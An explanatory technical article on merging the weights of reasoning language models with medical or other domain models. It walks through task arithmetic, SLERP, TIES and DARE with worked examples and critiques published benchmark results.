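# Adding reasoning to specialised language models by merging weights: methods, failures and safety checks

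## Reasoning models, domain models and what it means to merge them

Model merging combines two or more existing neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their stored numbers. Language model developers use it mostly to combine skills that different teams have trained into different copies of the same original model. Since 2025 several research groups have tried the awkward combination of a model that works through a problem at length before answering and one that specialises in medicine, finance or a single language.

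A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers by which each layer of the network multiplies the previous layer's output. A model whose name ends in "7B" has about seven billion weights. During training, an optimiser compares the model's prediction with the correct continuation, computes the gradient for every weight (how the error would change if that weight moved slightly), and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. The first and longest round of training, on general text, is called pretraining and produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues training from the base model's weights on a narrower set of examples. It changes the values of the weights slightly but keeps the network's layout, so the ten-millionth weight of a medical model corresponds to the ten-millionth weight of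 its base model, and anyone with both files can subtract one from the other.

### How the two parents come about

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before its answer, which may run to thousands of tokens and include checks and abandoned attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one way to produce such a model. DeepSeek-AI trained its pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on mathematics, coding and logic questions with checkable answers, and at this stage gave it no worked solutions to imitate. The model made 16 attempts at each question. A program scored each attempt on whether the final answer was right and whether the working sat between the required tags. The optimiser then made attempts that beat their group's average more likely and the others less likely. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students, rose from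 15.6% to 77.9%. Responses grew steadily longer, and words that mark second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent.

Merging experiments mostly use smaller models derived from this work. DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned six open models on 800,000 samples to imitate the large model's output, a procedure called distillation. One of the six, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is a common reasoning parent. It learned to reason at length by imitation, with no reinforcement learning at that step.

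Domain models are trained more simply. For *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining eight Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text, using only next-token prediction. Other teams fine-tune on questions and answers from the field. Neither method rewards the model for working through a problem, and the model may learn the field's style sooner than its facts. In the German experiment, a judge model's preference for the adapted models' answers reached 90% of its eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions took 3.5 billion. Only six models allowed a direct comparison, and the difference falls just short of conventional significance (p = 0.06).

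A domain model can also lack ordinary skills, such as following instructions. In *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following*, Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 282 billion tokens of medical literature, guidelines and hospital notes to produce GatorTronLlama. It scored 0.22 on a test of following instructions, while Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same base model scored 0.53. Lyu and colleagues treat this as forgetting, but GatorTronLlama started from the base model, which never had Meta's instruction training.

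### What each parent lacks

The scores of a medical model and a reasoning model before merging show why it could be useful to combine them. In *RCP-Merging*, which introduced the merging method of that name, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B, a medical model, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model. The medical model correctly answered 53.5% of MedQA's medical exam questions and none of the AIME problems. The reasoning model correctly answered 30.2% of the MedQA questions and 56.7% of the AIME problems.

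The table gives their scores in percent and describes each benchmark in a line. The domain model is Meditron3 except in the last row, where it is WiroAI-Finance-Qwen-7B. This comparison did not include MATH-500, but other merging studies commonly use it.

| Benchmark | What it contains | Base (Qwen2.5-7B) | Domain model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems that take several steps | 69.4 | 81.5 | 86.7 |
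| MATH-500 | 500 competition problems at five levels of difficulty | – | – | – |
| AIME 2024 | Problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, each with a number as its answer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 56.7 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks; tests check whether the code works | 50.6 | 54.3 | 76.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems from a pool that its maintainers keep renewing | 12.4 | 2.2 | 29.8 |
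| GPQA | Doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology | 7.6 | 9.6 | 15.2 |
| MedQA | Questions from medical examinations | 22.9 | 53.5 | 30.2 |
| PubMedQA | Questions about biomedical research papers | 32.5 | 51.0 | 38.0 |
| ConvFinQA | Chained questions about figures in financial reports | 50.3 | 58.7 | 36.2 |

The two models' outputs differ as much as their scores. On MedQA, the medical model's answers averaged 1.5 tokens, in effect just an option letter, while the reasoning model's averaged 1,549. On AIME, the averages were 1,745 and 31,946 tokens, respectively.

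Yang, Wang and colleagues allowed the reasoning model 32,768 tokens per answer but the medical model at most 2,048, too few for a long chain of thought. Some of the average lengths they report exceed those limits (5,515 tokens for the medical model on LiveCodeBench), so the lengths are usable only as orders of magnitude. All three models score below the roughly 25% that blind guessing would earn on GPQA, a four-option test. The scores probably depend partly on whether a model put its answer in a form that the grader could read.

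AIME 2024 has only thirty problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and results vary between laboratories. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026) reports 43.3% for the same reasoning model, which is 13 problems solved rather than 17. The gap between the parents is larger than this variation, since the domain model solved none of the thirty problems and scored 23 points higher on MedQA. Small differences between merges tested in different papers are less reliable.

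### What the alternatives cost

The obvious alternative is to train a medical model to reason. *From Conflict to Consensus* (2026) describes one such model, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, as a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct optimised for long reasoning and self-correction on medical problems. *CLR-voyance* (2026) reports a newer attempt, which trained Qwen3-8B and MedGemma-4B on clinical reasoning, first by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. This training needs cases with good reasoning attached, or at least answers that someone can grade. A program can grade answers in mathematics, but *CLR-voyance* needed a judge model with rubrics. Yang, Wang and colleagues give the difficulty of getting good reasoning data in specialist fields as a main motive for merging.

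Training also takes computing time. DeepSeek-AI reported that training R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at rental prices, on top of the cost of the base model. R1 has more than 600 billion weights, and an 8B model would need far less. Training in a single field can also damage a model's existing abilities. *CLR-voyance* cites this as a known effect of reinforcement learning in one domain and, to remedy it, merges the trained weight changes back into the base model.

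Another option is to keep both models and run them side by side. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey from Tencent, that an ensemble, which pools the predictions of several models, has to run all of them for each answer, while a merged model takes no more compute to run than one parent. A router that sends each question to the more suitable model saves some of that compute, but it does little for a medical case that needs both specialist knowledge and long reasoning, because only one of the two models answers.

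Merging takes very little compute. Lyu and colleagues produced nine merges of GatorTronLlama with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 40 minutes on one GPU, using no labelled data. Fine-tuning GatorTronLlama on medical instructions took 18 hours and 20 minutes on the same hardware and required 409,593 labelled examples. The 40 minutes exclude testing the merges and training the clinical parent on 282 billion tokens. The saving therefore goes to groups that can download parent models someone else has paid to train, which is roughly the position of most hospitals and small laboratories. The experiment combined medical knowledge with instruction-following, so its timings don't show whether long reasoning would survive merging.

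### Task vectors, merge ratios and calibration sets

The basic quantity in most merging methods comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. A task vector τ is a fine-tuned model's weights minus the weights of its base model, taken number by number:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(base)

Adding it back with a scaling factor λ gives a new model:

θ(new) = θ(base) + λτ

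With λ = 1 this gives the fine-tuned model, and with λ = 0 the base model. Merging two parents means adding two task vectors. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in the medical model and 0.48 in the reasoning model. The task vectors are +0.03 and −0.02 at that position, and adding half of each to the base weight gives 0.505. The factor λ is the merge ratio, which may be one number for the whole merge or a separate one for each parent. In methods that average two models directly, without using the base model, the merge ratio is each parent's share of the average.

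In this example, the parents pull the weight in opposite directions, and the merged value matches neither parent's. When such conflicts make the merged model lose one parent's ability, researchers call it interference. Many methods try to limit interference by working out which weights matter to which parent. To do this, they run a small set of examples, called a calibration set, through the parents and measure how sensitive the output is to each weight. Yang, Wang and colleagues use calibration examples from both medicine and reasoning.

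Ilharco and colleagues showed that task vectors carry abilities. When they added pairs of these vectors to an image classifier, the combined model kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialists. Subtracting a vector trained on toxic comments cut the share of toxic output from GPT-2 Large from 4.8% to 0.8%. These results are a reason to try a reasoning merge, but they don't show how well it will work, because classifying a picture is a much shorter task than sustaining an argument over several thousand tokens.

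### Why the average of two networks can work at all

Averaging the weights of two networks that started from different random weights generally produces a network that performs poorly. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their connecting weights, doesn't change what a network computes. Separately trained networks therefore represent similar features in different units, and averaging them mixes unrelated weights. Two models fine-tuned from the same base model keep the order of units from pretraining, so their weights correspond.

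Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured how much shared history is enough. They trained two copies of an image network on the same data in different random orders, then tested thirty evenly spaced mixtures on the straight line between the finished copies. When the copies parted at random initialisation, the error in the middle rose to the level of guessing for every network except the smallest. When they parted a little later, after 3% of training for one network and 20% for a larger one, the error stayed flat. This flatness is linear mode connectivity. Song and Zheng define it through the loss L, the quantity that training minimises: for every mixture θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂ with α between 0 and 1,

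L(θ(α)) ≤ max(L(θ₁), L(θ₂)) + ε

where ε is a small tolerance. They add a bound on the halfway point. Its loss can exceed the average loss of the two parents by at most a constant times the squared distance between them, so parents that have moved less from their common start are safer to average. The constant depends on how sharply the loss surface curves, which nobody knows for a given pair of language models.

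Evidence on fine-tuned models mostly agrees. In image recognition, *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) found that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights end up close together in one basin, a connected region of low loss. On language tasks, however, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that models with the same pretrained start settled in a small set of basins with barriers between them. The picture for recent language models looks more favourable. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compared two models trained from the same start by very different algorithms and found no significant drop at any of three points between them.

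Yang, Si and colleagues merged the Instruct version of Qwen3-4B-2507, which answers directly, with the Thinking version, which reasons at length first. Average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks rose smoothly from 78.4% for Instruct to 85.3% for an equal mixture of the two and 88.2% for Thinking. This rise is better evidence that the models can be merged than the cosine similarity above 0.99 also reported between their weights, since any two models that have changed only slightly from a shared starting point will be that similar.

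Neither of those Qwen models is a domain model, though, and paired models from different teams may have less in common than you would expect from their names. Yang, Wang and colleagues take Qwen2.5-7B as the base model for both parent models, but DeepSeek-AI lists Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the starting point for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

Meeting the definition is also not enough for a successful merge. Frankle and colleagues' copies had learned the same task, so the models at both ends of the line were good at it. A medical model and a reasoning model are each poor at the other's work, and the inequality only requires the mixture to be about as good as the worse of the two. A merge that solved no AIME problems would satisfy it on AIME, because the medical parent solves none either. Connectivity makes output collapse (incoherent, repetitive or empty text) less likely, but only tests can show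 whether a merge keeps both skills. The tests should include hard questions, because *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tolerate smaller changes to their weights on GPQA than on easier material.

### What "training-free" covers

Papers on merging often call their methods training-free, meaning that no optimiser changes any weight during the merge. These methods may still use data. Plain averaging needs only the two model files. Methods with a calibration set run examples through the parent models, and some also compute gradients, which takes most of the computation in a training step, but skip the update that normally follows. *RCP-Merging* and *ReasonAny* (2026) both compute gradients, and *ReasonAny* acknowledges that this takes more computation than simple averaging.

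Choosing the merge ratio usually requires data too. Ilharco and colleagues chose theirs using held-out validation examples. Lyu and colleagues selected their best merges using the same medical and instruction-following benchmarks on which they report results, which probably inflates the scores of those merges a little.

FuseLLM often appears as a baseline, but it falls outside the definition of merging. The method, introduced in *Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models* (2024), matches up the source models' tokens, combines the probabilities that each model assigns to the next token, and trains a target model on the result. In the comparison in *Probabilistic Token Alignment for Large Language Model Fusion* (2025), FuseLLM is a Llama-2 7B model trained on the MiniPile text collection. Yang, Wang and colleagues list FuseLLM among methods that do arithmetic on weights, even though they mention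 its "lightweight continual training phase". In their medical comparison, it scored 26.7% on AIME 2024, while six of the training-free baselines scored zero. Their list of baseline settings omits FuseLLM, so it is hard to tell how much of that lead came from training.

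## How the standard formulas combine two models

New merging methods usually have to beat five older formulas: linear averaging, spherical linear interpolation (SLERP), task arithmetic, TIES and DARE. All five need only the model files, and none uses information about what a weight does in the network. An example with four weights shows how they differ. The rows are the two parents' task vectors.

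| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning change | +0.02 | −0.01 | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| Domain change | +0.20 | +0.10 | −0.30 | 0.00 |

In this invented example, weights 1 to 3 have moved about ten times as far in the domain parent as in the reasoning parent, and weights 2 and 3 have moved in opposite directions in the two models. Real changes are smaller. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, found that fine-tuning on example answers usually moves a weight by less than 0.002, while continued pretraining soon produces changes of around 0.03. A tenfold gap between two parents is therefore plausible if one of them went through continued pretraining.

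### Linear averaging

In linear averaging, the merge ratio α is the domain parent's share:

θ(merged) = (1 − α)θ(reasoning) + αθ(domain)

Both parents contain the same base weights, so averaging them keeps the base and mixes only their changes from it. With α = 0.5, the merged model differs from the base by (0.11, 0.045, −0.135, 0.005). Reasoning training raised weight 3 by 0.03, but the merge lowers it by 0.135. The domain parent's weight 4 is the same as the base's, so averaging halves the reasoning change there.

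Song and Zheng point out that uniform averaging treats every weight as equally important. They also describe a safeguard, the "greedy soup", which adds a model to the average only if the result does better on held-out examples. With two parents, this is a single check of whether the merged model does better than the parent you started from.

### SLERP

Averaging two long lists of numbers tends to shrink them. If you picture each model as an arrow from zero, the midpoint of the straight line between two arrowheads lies closer to zero than the arrowheads do, unless the arrows point the same way. SLERP follows an arc instead:

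θ(merged) = [sin((1 − α)Ω) / sin Ω] θ(reasoning) + [sin(αΩ) / sin Ω] θ(domain)

Here Ω is the angle between the two arrows. The formula works on complete weights, so the example needs base values. Suppose all four are 0.50. The reasoning parent is then (0.52, 0.49, 0.53, 0.51), the domain parent is (0.70, 0.60, 0.20, 0.50), and the angle between them is about 21 degrees. At the halfway point, SLERP multiplies each parent by 0.509 instead of 0.5, so every merged weight is 1.8% larger than in the plain average. Measured from the base, the changes are (0.121, 0.055, −0.129, 0.014). Nearly all of weight 4's increase over the plain average comes from enlarging the base value of 0.50, not from recovering its reasoning change.

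SLERP assumes that the overall length and direction of a model's weight vector matter, and it gives no individual weight special importance. Song and Zheng write that the arc between the two parents keeps this length constant, but that is exactly true only if both parents have the same length.

The correction is tiny for closely related models. At a cosine similarity of 0.99, the halfway SLERP merge is the plain average enlarged by 0.25%, and the Qwen3 Instruct and Thinking models discussed earlier were more similar than that. Test results fit this calculation. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, merged sets of eight models, each fine-tuned on a different language task. For five Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, the average accuracy loss under SLERP and linear averaging differed by no more than 0.6 percentage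 points. The difference was larger for some older T5 models. Song and Zheng say SLERP keeps more ability than uniform averaging when the parents' tasks are far apart, but that the benefit fades when the parents are already well connected.

### Task arithmetic

For two parents, the task arithmetic formula is:

θ(merged) = θ(base) + λ(reasoning)τ(reasoning) + λ(domain)τ(domain)

When both ratios are 0.5, this is the same as the linear average. But the ratios don't have to add up to one, so the merge can include the full change from both parents. In the example, setting both ratios to 1 gives (0.22, 0.09, −0.27, 0.01). Setting both to 0.4, which researchers often do when they have no data for tuning, gives (0.088, 0.036, −0.108, 0.004).

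Song and Zheng state the main assumption, which is that task vectors are roughly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity close to zero. Adding one vector then barely affects the model's movement along the other. In the example, the cosine is −0.41 and the domain vector is much longer than the reasoning vector, so adding the full domain vector moves the model backwards along the reasoning direction by four times the length of the reasoning vector. Even orthogonal changes can interact, including when they affect different weights, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights.

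Separate ratios can correct the difference in size between the parents' changes. If the user keeps the reasoning ratio at 1 and sets the domain ratio to 0.1, the example gives (0.04, 0, 0, 0.01). The parents now contribute about equally, but their changes cancel at weights 2 and 3, and the merge applies only a tenth of the change from domain training.

### TIES

TIES is meant to stop this cancelling. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) attributes interference to small changes that contribute little to one parent's skill but dilute the other parent's changes, and to pairs of changes with opposite signs. The method has three steps.

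1. **Trim.** In each task vector, keep the k% of changes that are largest in absolute size and set the others to zero. Call the trimmed vector τ̂.
2. **Elect a sign.** At each weight, add up the trimmed changes from all parents and keep the sign of the sum: γ = sign(Σ τ̂).
3. **Average those that agree.** At each weight, take the mean of the nonzero changes whose sign is γ, and ignore the rest. Multiply the result by λ and add it to the base model.

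In the example, keeping half of the entries in each vector leaves (0.02, 0, 0.03, 0) for reasoning and (0.20, 0, −0.30, 0) for the domain. The sums are 0.22 at weight 1 and −0.27 at weight 3, so the elected signs are plus and minus. Both changes at weight 1 are positive, and their mean is 0.11. At weight 3 only the domain change has the elected sign, so the result is −0.30. With λ = 1 the merged change is (0.11, 0, −0.30, 0).

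The reasoning parent's largest change, at weight 3, disappears because the domain change there is larger and determines the sign. The small reasoning change at weight 4 also disappears, although no domain change competed with it. The sign election adds up the sizes of the changes in each direction rather than counting models, although Song and Zheng describe it as majority voting. With two parents, the larger change therefore always determines the sign.

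A real merge may lose less of the reasoning training than this example does. If TIES keeps 20% of each vector and the two parents' largest changes fall in unrelated places, 80% of the reasoning changes that survive trimming don't overlap with a surviving domain change and enter the merged model at full strength. About half of the remaining 20% would have the opposite sign to the domain change, so the sign vote would remove roughly a tenth of the surviving reasoning changes if the domain changes were always larger. The loss will be greater if both kinds of training concentrate their large changes in the same weights.

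Yadav and colleagues found that, across eleven task-specific models, keeping only the largest 20% of changes gave about the same average performance as keeping them all, which supports trimming. Their merging results were more mixed. When they tuned the settings on held-out data, TIES scored 76.9% on a set of language tasks with T5-Large, compared with 73.3% for task arithmetic. With fixed settings and the smaller T5-Base, TIES scored 69.7% and task arithmetic 73.2%. These models predate the current generation, and none of the tasks required a long chain of thought.

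### DARE and its noise

Yu and colleagues introduced DARE ("drop and rescale") as a step to apply to each task vector before another formula, such as task arithmetic, combines the vectors. DARE sets each change in a task vector to zero with probability p, a drop rate the user picks, and divides each surviving change by 1 − p to make up for the missing ones.

With p = 0.5, each surviving change is doubled. Suppose the reasoning changes survive at weights 1 and 4, and the domain changes survive at weights 2 and 3. The reasoning vector becomes (0.04, 0, 0, 0.02) and the domain vector becomes (0, 0.20, −0.60, 0). Task arithmetic with both ratios at 0.5 then gives (0.02, 0.10, −0.30, 0.01). If the opposite changes had survived, the result would have been (0.20, −0.01, 0.03, 0). The average of these two results is exactly the linear average, but a single merge produces only one of them.

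DARE turns the original change δ into δ̂, which equals δ/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p and zero otherwise. A single outcome can therefore differ from δ by the gap between δ and either of these values.

Expected value: E[δ̂] = (1 − p) · δ/(1 − p) = δ

Expected square: E[δ̂²] = (1 − p) · δ²/(1 − p)² = δ²/(1 − p)

Variance: Var(δ̂) = δ²/(1 − p) − δ² = δ²p/(1 − p)

The expected value is correct at any drop rate, but the variance grows quickly as the rate rises. At p = 0.9 the variance is 9δ², so the standard deviation is three times the size of the change. At p = 0.99 it is almost ten times the size. For the domain change of −0.30 at weight 3, dropping 90% gives a standard deviation of 0.90, which is thirty times the reasoning change at the same weight. If the domain change is kept, it becomes −3.0.

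Yu and colleagues prove only that each unit in a layer has the same output on average after DARE as before it. The noise in that output grows with the size of the changes. For a unit with 1,000 inputs, all of size 1, dropping 90% of the changes independently gives the output a standard deviation of 0.19 if each change is 0.002, and 2.8 if each is 0.03. DARE is therefore safe for small changes and dangerous for large ones, and the boundary depends on how large the unit's output normally is.

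Yu and colleagues tested DARE, which drops some of the weight changes made by fine-tuning and rescales the rest, on Llama-family models. When they dropped 90% of the changes in WizardMath-7B, a model fine-tuned for mathematics, its layers' outputs kept a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the originals. Without rescaling, the similarity fell to about 0.68. They recommend DARE for changes within about 0.002 and warn that it may fail for larger ones, as it did when they measured a coding model's changes from the wrong base model.

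TIES assumes that the large changes matter, whereas DARE assumes that no particular change does, so a random tenth of them, scaled up, can stand in for the whole. Yu and colleagues compared random dropping with trimming by size and found that random dropping preserved more skill in most tests, especially at high drop rates. The small changes, taken together, evidently matter in those models. Trimming by size and then rescaling worked far worse than trimming alone: at a drop rate of 0.7, 7B models fell from 46.7% to 0.4% on GSM8K. This is because rescaling enlarges the changes that were already the biggest. In the example, keeping the larger half of the domain vector and doubling it gives (0.40, 0, −0.60, 0).

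In merging, DARE gave modest and uneven gains. Yu and colleagues merged three versions of Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned separately for instruction following, mathematics and code. Adding DARE to task arithmetic raised the HumanEval score from 18.3% to 23.2% but lowered the GSM8K score from 58.5% to 56.5%. One of their 7B merges ranked first on a public leaderboard in January 2024 with an average of 75.49, only 0.2 points above one of the models it combined.

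### When size stands in for importance

The example raises the concern that formulas that treat larger changes as more important favour whichever parent moved further. Linear averaging and task arithmetic do this implicitly, since a change ten times as large contributes ten times as much to the sum, while TIES does it by an explicit rule. In the example, the TIES merged change has a cosine of −0.55 with the reasoning vector, compared with −0.41 for the domain vector, so it points further away from the reasoning parent than the domain model did before merging.

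Within one parent, the size of a weight's change is a reasonable guide to its importance, as the trimming experiment showed, but size is much less reliable for comparing weights between parents. Song and Zheng list learning rate, dataset size and length of training among the factors that determine how large a model's changes are. None of these factors shows how much a skill depends on a given weight. Song and Zheng also warn that a heavily trained parent can overwhelm a more lightly trained one.

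In *RCP-Merging*, Yang and colleagues argue that under both TIES and DARE, large domain changes can easily overwrite smaller reasoning changes that matter more. They describe DARE as rescaling the larger weights, but it actually rescales whatever survives a random draw, regardless of size. Their criticism therefore fits TIES better than DARE, where the problem with a large domain change is noise.

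The criticism also holds only if the reasoning parent moved less. A medical model that went through continued pretraining may well have moved further than one fine-tuned on reasoning examples, but a long reasoning run could reverse the order, and so could measuring the changes from a base model that isn't the true ancestor. Anyone with the files can check by computing the length of both task vectors before merging. If the lengths differ greatly, unequal merge ratios can compensate. Song and Zheng describe a newer method, CABS, that evens out the parents' contributions during the merge. Other recent methods use gradients from a calibration set instead of size.

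### How researchers rate these formulas now

More elaborate formulas have not clearly beaten simple ones on recent language models. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) covered four model families, with twelve fine-tuned models for each base model and sixteen benchmarks. Only task arithmetic reliably produced merges that beat both the base model and every parent. TIES and four newer methods gave no such gains and reduced performance when their settings were poor. Song and Zheng's survey repeats this finding as a caution against assuming that advances on smaller models carry over to large language models.

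That study's test was demanding and doesn't quite fit the case here, because a medical reasoning merge would be useful if it kept most of both skills, even if it never beat the medical parent on medicine. The study also merged a mixed collection of models rather than a matched pair of reasoning and domain models. Still, after its results, we can't presume that TIES is better because it handles sign conflicts. Cao and colleagues also found that TIES did about as well as plain averaging on some Qwen2.5 models and clearly worse on others, while DARE often had the largest losses. For medicine, Song and Zheng cite a comparison of six merging techniques on medical models derived from Mistral-7B, which found that simple averaging is a robust baseline that needs little compute.

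The choice of score affects these verdicts. A common measure is the retention ratio, which is the merged model's score on a task divided by the score of the parent that specialises in it. If a merged model keeps all of the medical parent's accuracy but solves no AIME problems, the arithmetic mean of its two retention ratios is 50%, which looks like partial success. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is zero. If a paper reports only an arithmetic mean across many benchmarks, readers may not be able to tell that the merged model has lost its reasoning ability.

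Testing each skill separately can also miss a failure to combine them. Song and Zheng cite work in which the reported advantages of many merging methods shrank or vanished on questions that required the merged model to combine abilities. A difficult diagnosis requires the same combination, so separate scores on MedQA and AIME are weak evidence that a merged model can reason about patients. One formula's failure does not rule out the others. The survey also cites a 2026 study in which the properties that predicted a successful merge differed considerably between methods.

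### MergeKit and the settings it leaves open

MergeKit, an open-source toolkit that Goddard and colleagues described in 2024, implements all five formulas, so most users don't program them themselves. The user specifies the parent models, the formula and its settings, and the software applies the formula to the weight files and saves a new model. Yu and colleagues made their leaderboard merges on ordinary processors, without a GPU.

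The settings matter at least as much as the choice of formula. The table lists the settings each formula requires, with values from the original experiments where Yadav and colleagues or Yu and colleagues reported them.

| Formula | Uses the base model? | What the user chooses | Published values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear averaging | No | Each parent's share | Equal shares |
| SLERP | No | Position α between two parents | – |
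| Task arithmetic | Yes | λ, shared or one per parent | 0.4 without tuning; 0.5 or 1.0 in a search |
| TIES | Yes | Share of changes to keep; λ | 20% and λ = 1 without tuning; 50%, 70% or 90% in a search |
| DARE | Yes | Drop rate p; λ; random seed | p from 0.1 to 0.9, and 0.99 |

By default, TIES keeps 20% of the changes in each vector, or roughly one in four in the four-weight example. Only the change to weight 3 then remains in each vector. The merge uses the domain model's change to that weight, so nothing from the reasoning model is left. Any report of DARE results should include the random seed, because two runs with the same drop rate produce different models.

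Choosing the base model also takes care, because the software can subtract any two models of the same shape, whether or not one descends from the other. The choice can also alter the formula, so a paper that reports using TIES may have used only part of it. For example, *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) used MergeKit's version of TIES to restore language skills to a model trained on images and text. It took the image-and-text model as the base and added changes from a single language model. With only one task vector, there were no sign conflicts to resolve, so the election had no effect and the method reduced to trimming and scaling.

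Finding good settings means testing several merges. Yu and colleagues' search for TIES allowed two values of λ and three shares of changes to keep, which makes six merges. The DeepSeek reasoning model averaged roughly 32,000 tokens per answer on AIME. At that length, running six merges through the thirty problems once would take almost six million tokens, and testing them on medical questions would take more.

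## What reasoning training changes in the weights, and whether the change can be moved

The standard formulas merge every difference between a reasoning model and its base model. Training on mathematics may teach a model to check its steps, but it also teaches mathematical facts, a way of formatting answers and a tendency to write at length. Several groups have tried to separate the reasoning from the rest before moving it to another model.

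### Subtracting a fine-tuned counterpart

Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, took two public versions of Qwen2.5, both trained on GSM8K's training questions. One had learned to imitate worked solutions. The other had gone through GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek-AI used for R1. The difference between the two is the "reasoning vector" v, which Zbeeb and colleagues add to a third model, the target:

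v = θ(reinforcement-trained) − θ(fine-tuned)

θ(new) = θ(target) + αv

The targets were the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, and α was 1. All the models must have the same layout and vocabulary, and ideally the same pretrained ancestor. The table gives accuracy in percent. The prompt in the third and sixth columns of scores is "Think step by step".

| Benchmark | 1.5B target | Plus vector | Plus vector and prompt | 7B target | Plus vector | Plus vector and prompt |
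|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 47.7 | 50.0 | 55.3 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| HumanEval | 54.9 | 57.1 | 59.2 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 25.6 | 27.1 | 27.2 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| BigBenchHard (logic puzzles and similar tasks) | 6.7 | 16.9 | 19.0 | 27.3 | 28.2 | 28.7 |

The paper's main gains, such as 4.9 points on GSM8K at 1.5B, include the effect of a prompt that Zbeeb and colleagues did not try on the unmodified target models. The vector alone added 2.6 points at 1.5B and 3.6 at 7B. Each score comes from a single run. A second table in the paper puts the 1.5B model at 45.7% unmodified and 49.4% with the vector and prompt, a gain of 3.7 points rather than 4.9.

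The low starting scores are a bigger problem. The 7B target scored 55.3% on GSM8K, lower than the 69.4% that Yang, Wang and colleagues measured for the Qwen2.5-7B base model, which has had no instruction tuning. The 1.5B target scored 6.7% on BigBenchHard, while guessing would score about 11% on the five tasks used. The targets probably lost many marks because of how they wrote their answers. If so, a vector that made answers easier to grade would raise the scores without improving the reasoning. Zbeeb and colleagues do observe more consistent formatting after adding the vector.

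Subtracting the vector from the 1.5B target cut its GSM8K score from 45.1% to 33.4%. Zbeeb and colleagues treat the opposite effects of adding and subtracting the vector as compelling evidence that it carries reasoning. The effects show that the target's score depends on this direction in the weights, but a direction that controlled answer format could produce the same effects.

### What the subtraction removes

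Suppose the reinforcement learning continued from the fine-tuned copy. The two possible subtractions then give:

θ(reinforcement-trained) − θ(base) = τ(fine-tuning) + τ(reinforcement)

θ(reinforcement-trained) − θ(fine-tuned) = τ(reinforcement)

Subtracting the base model leaves in the facts and style that the model picked up by imitating solutions. Subtracting the fine-tuned copy removes them.

But if the two copies started separately from the base model, the second subtraction gives τ(reinforcement) − τ(fine-tuning). What both copies learned cancels, and what only fine-tuning taught enters the vector with a minus sign. *Reasoning Vectors* is unclear about which happened. It says the GRPO model was "further trained" on the same data, while Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, describe the two copies as trained independently.

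The difference matters because fine-tuning usually moves the weights much further than reinforcement learning does. In *Decouple before Integration*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one fine-tuned and the other trained with reinforcement learning, on the same mathematics collection. The fine-tuning change was about 30 times as long as the reinforcement change. If that ratio held here and the two changes were at right angles, the reinforcement change would make up only about a thousandth of the reasoning vector's squared length, and adding the vector would mostly reverse the fine-tuning on GSM8K. Adding the reversed fine-tuning change alone would test this, but Zbeeb and colleagues report no such control.

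Even a clean reinforcement change contains everything that the reward encouraged, including answer format and any useful habit of writing more.

### Nearly orthogonal changes

Tang and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by training in sequence. Their method, Parametric Skill Transfer (PaST), fine-tunes a model on a set of documents, then trains it with reinforcement learning on questions about them. Subtracting the fine-tuned weights from the final weights gives a "skill vector", which PaST adds at full strength to a copy of the original model that has been fine-tuned on new documents. In most experiments they extracted the vector over two rounds with different documents, so that it would depend less on any one set.

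To justify the addition, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five long documents from the LooGLE benchmark, first by fine-tuning and then by GRPO, and computed the cosine similarity between the two weight changes in each part of the network. The average was −0.0018, so the changes were almost exactly at right angles. Two other tasks, one with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, gave −0.0019 and −0.0020.

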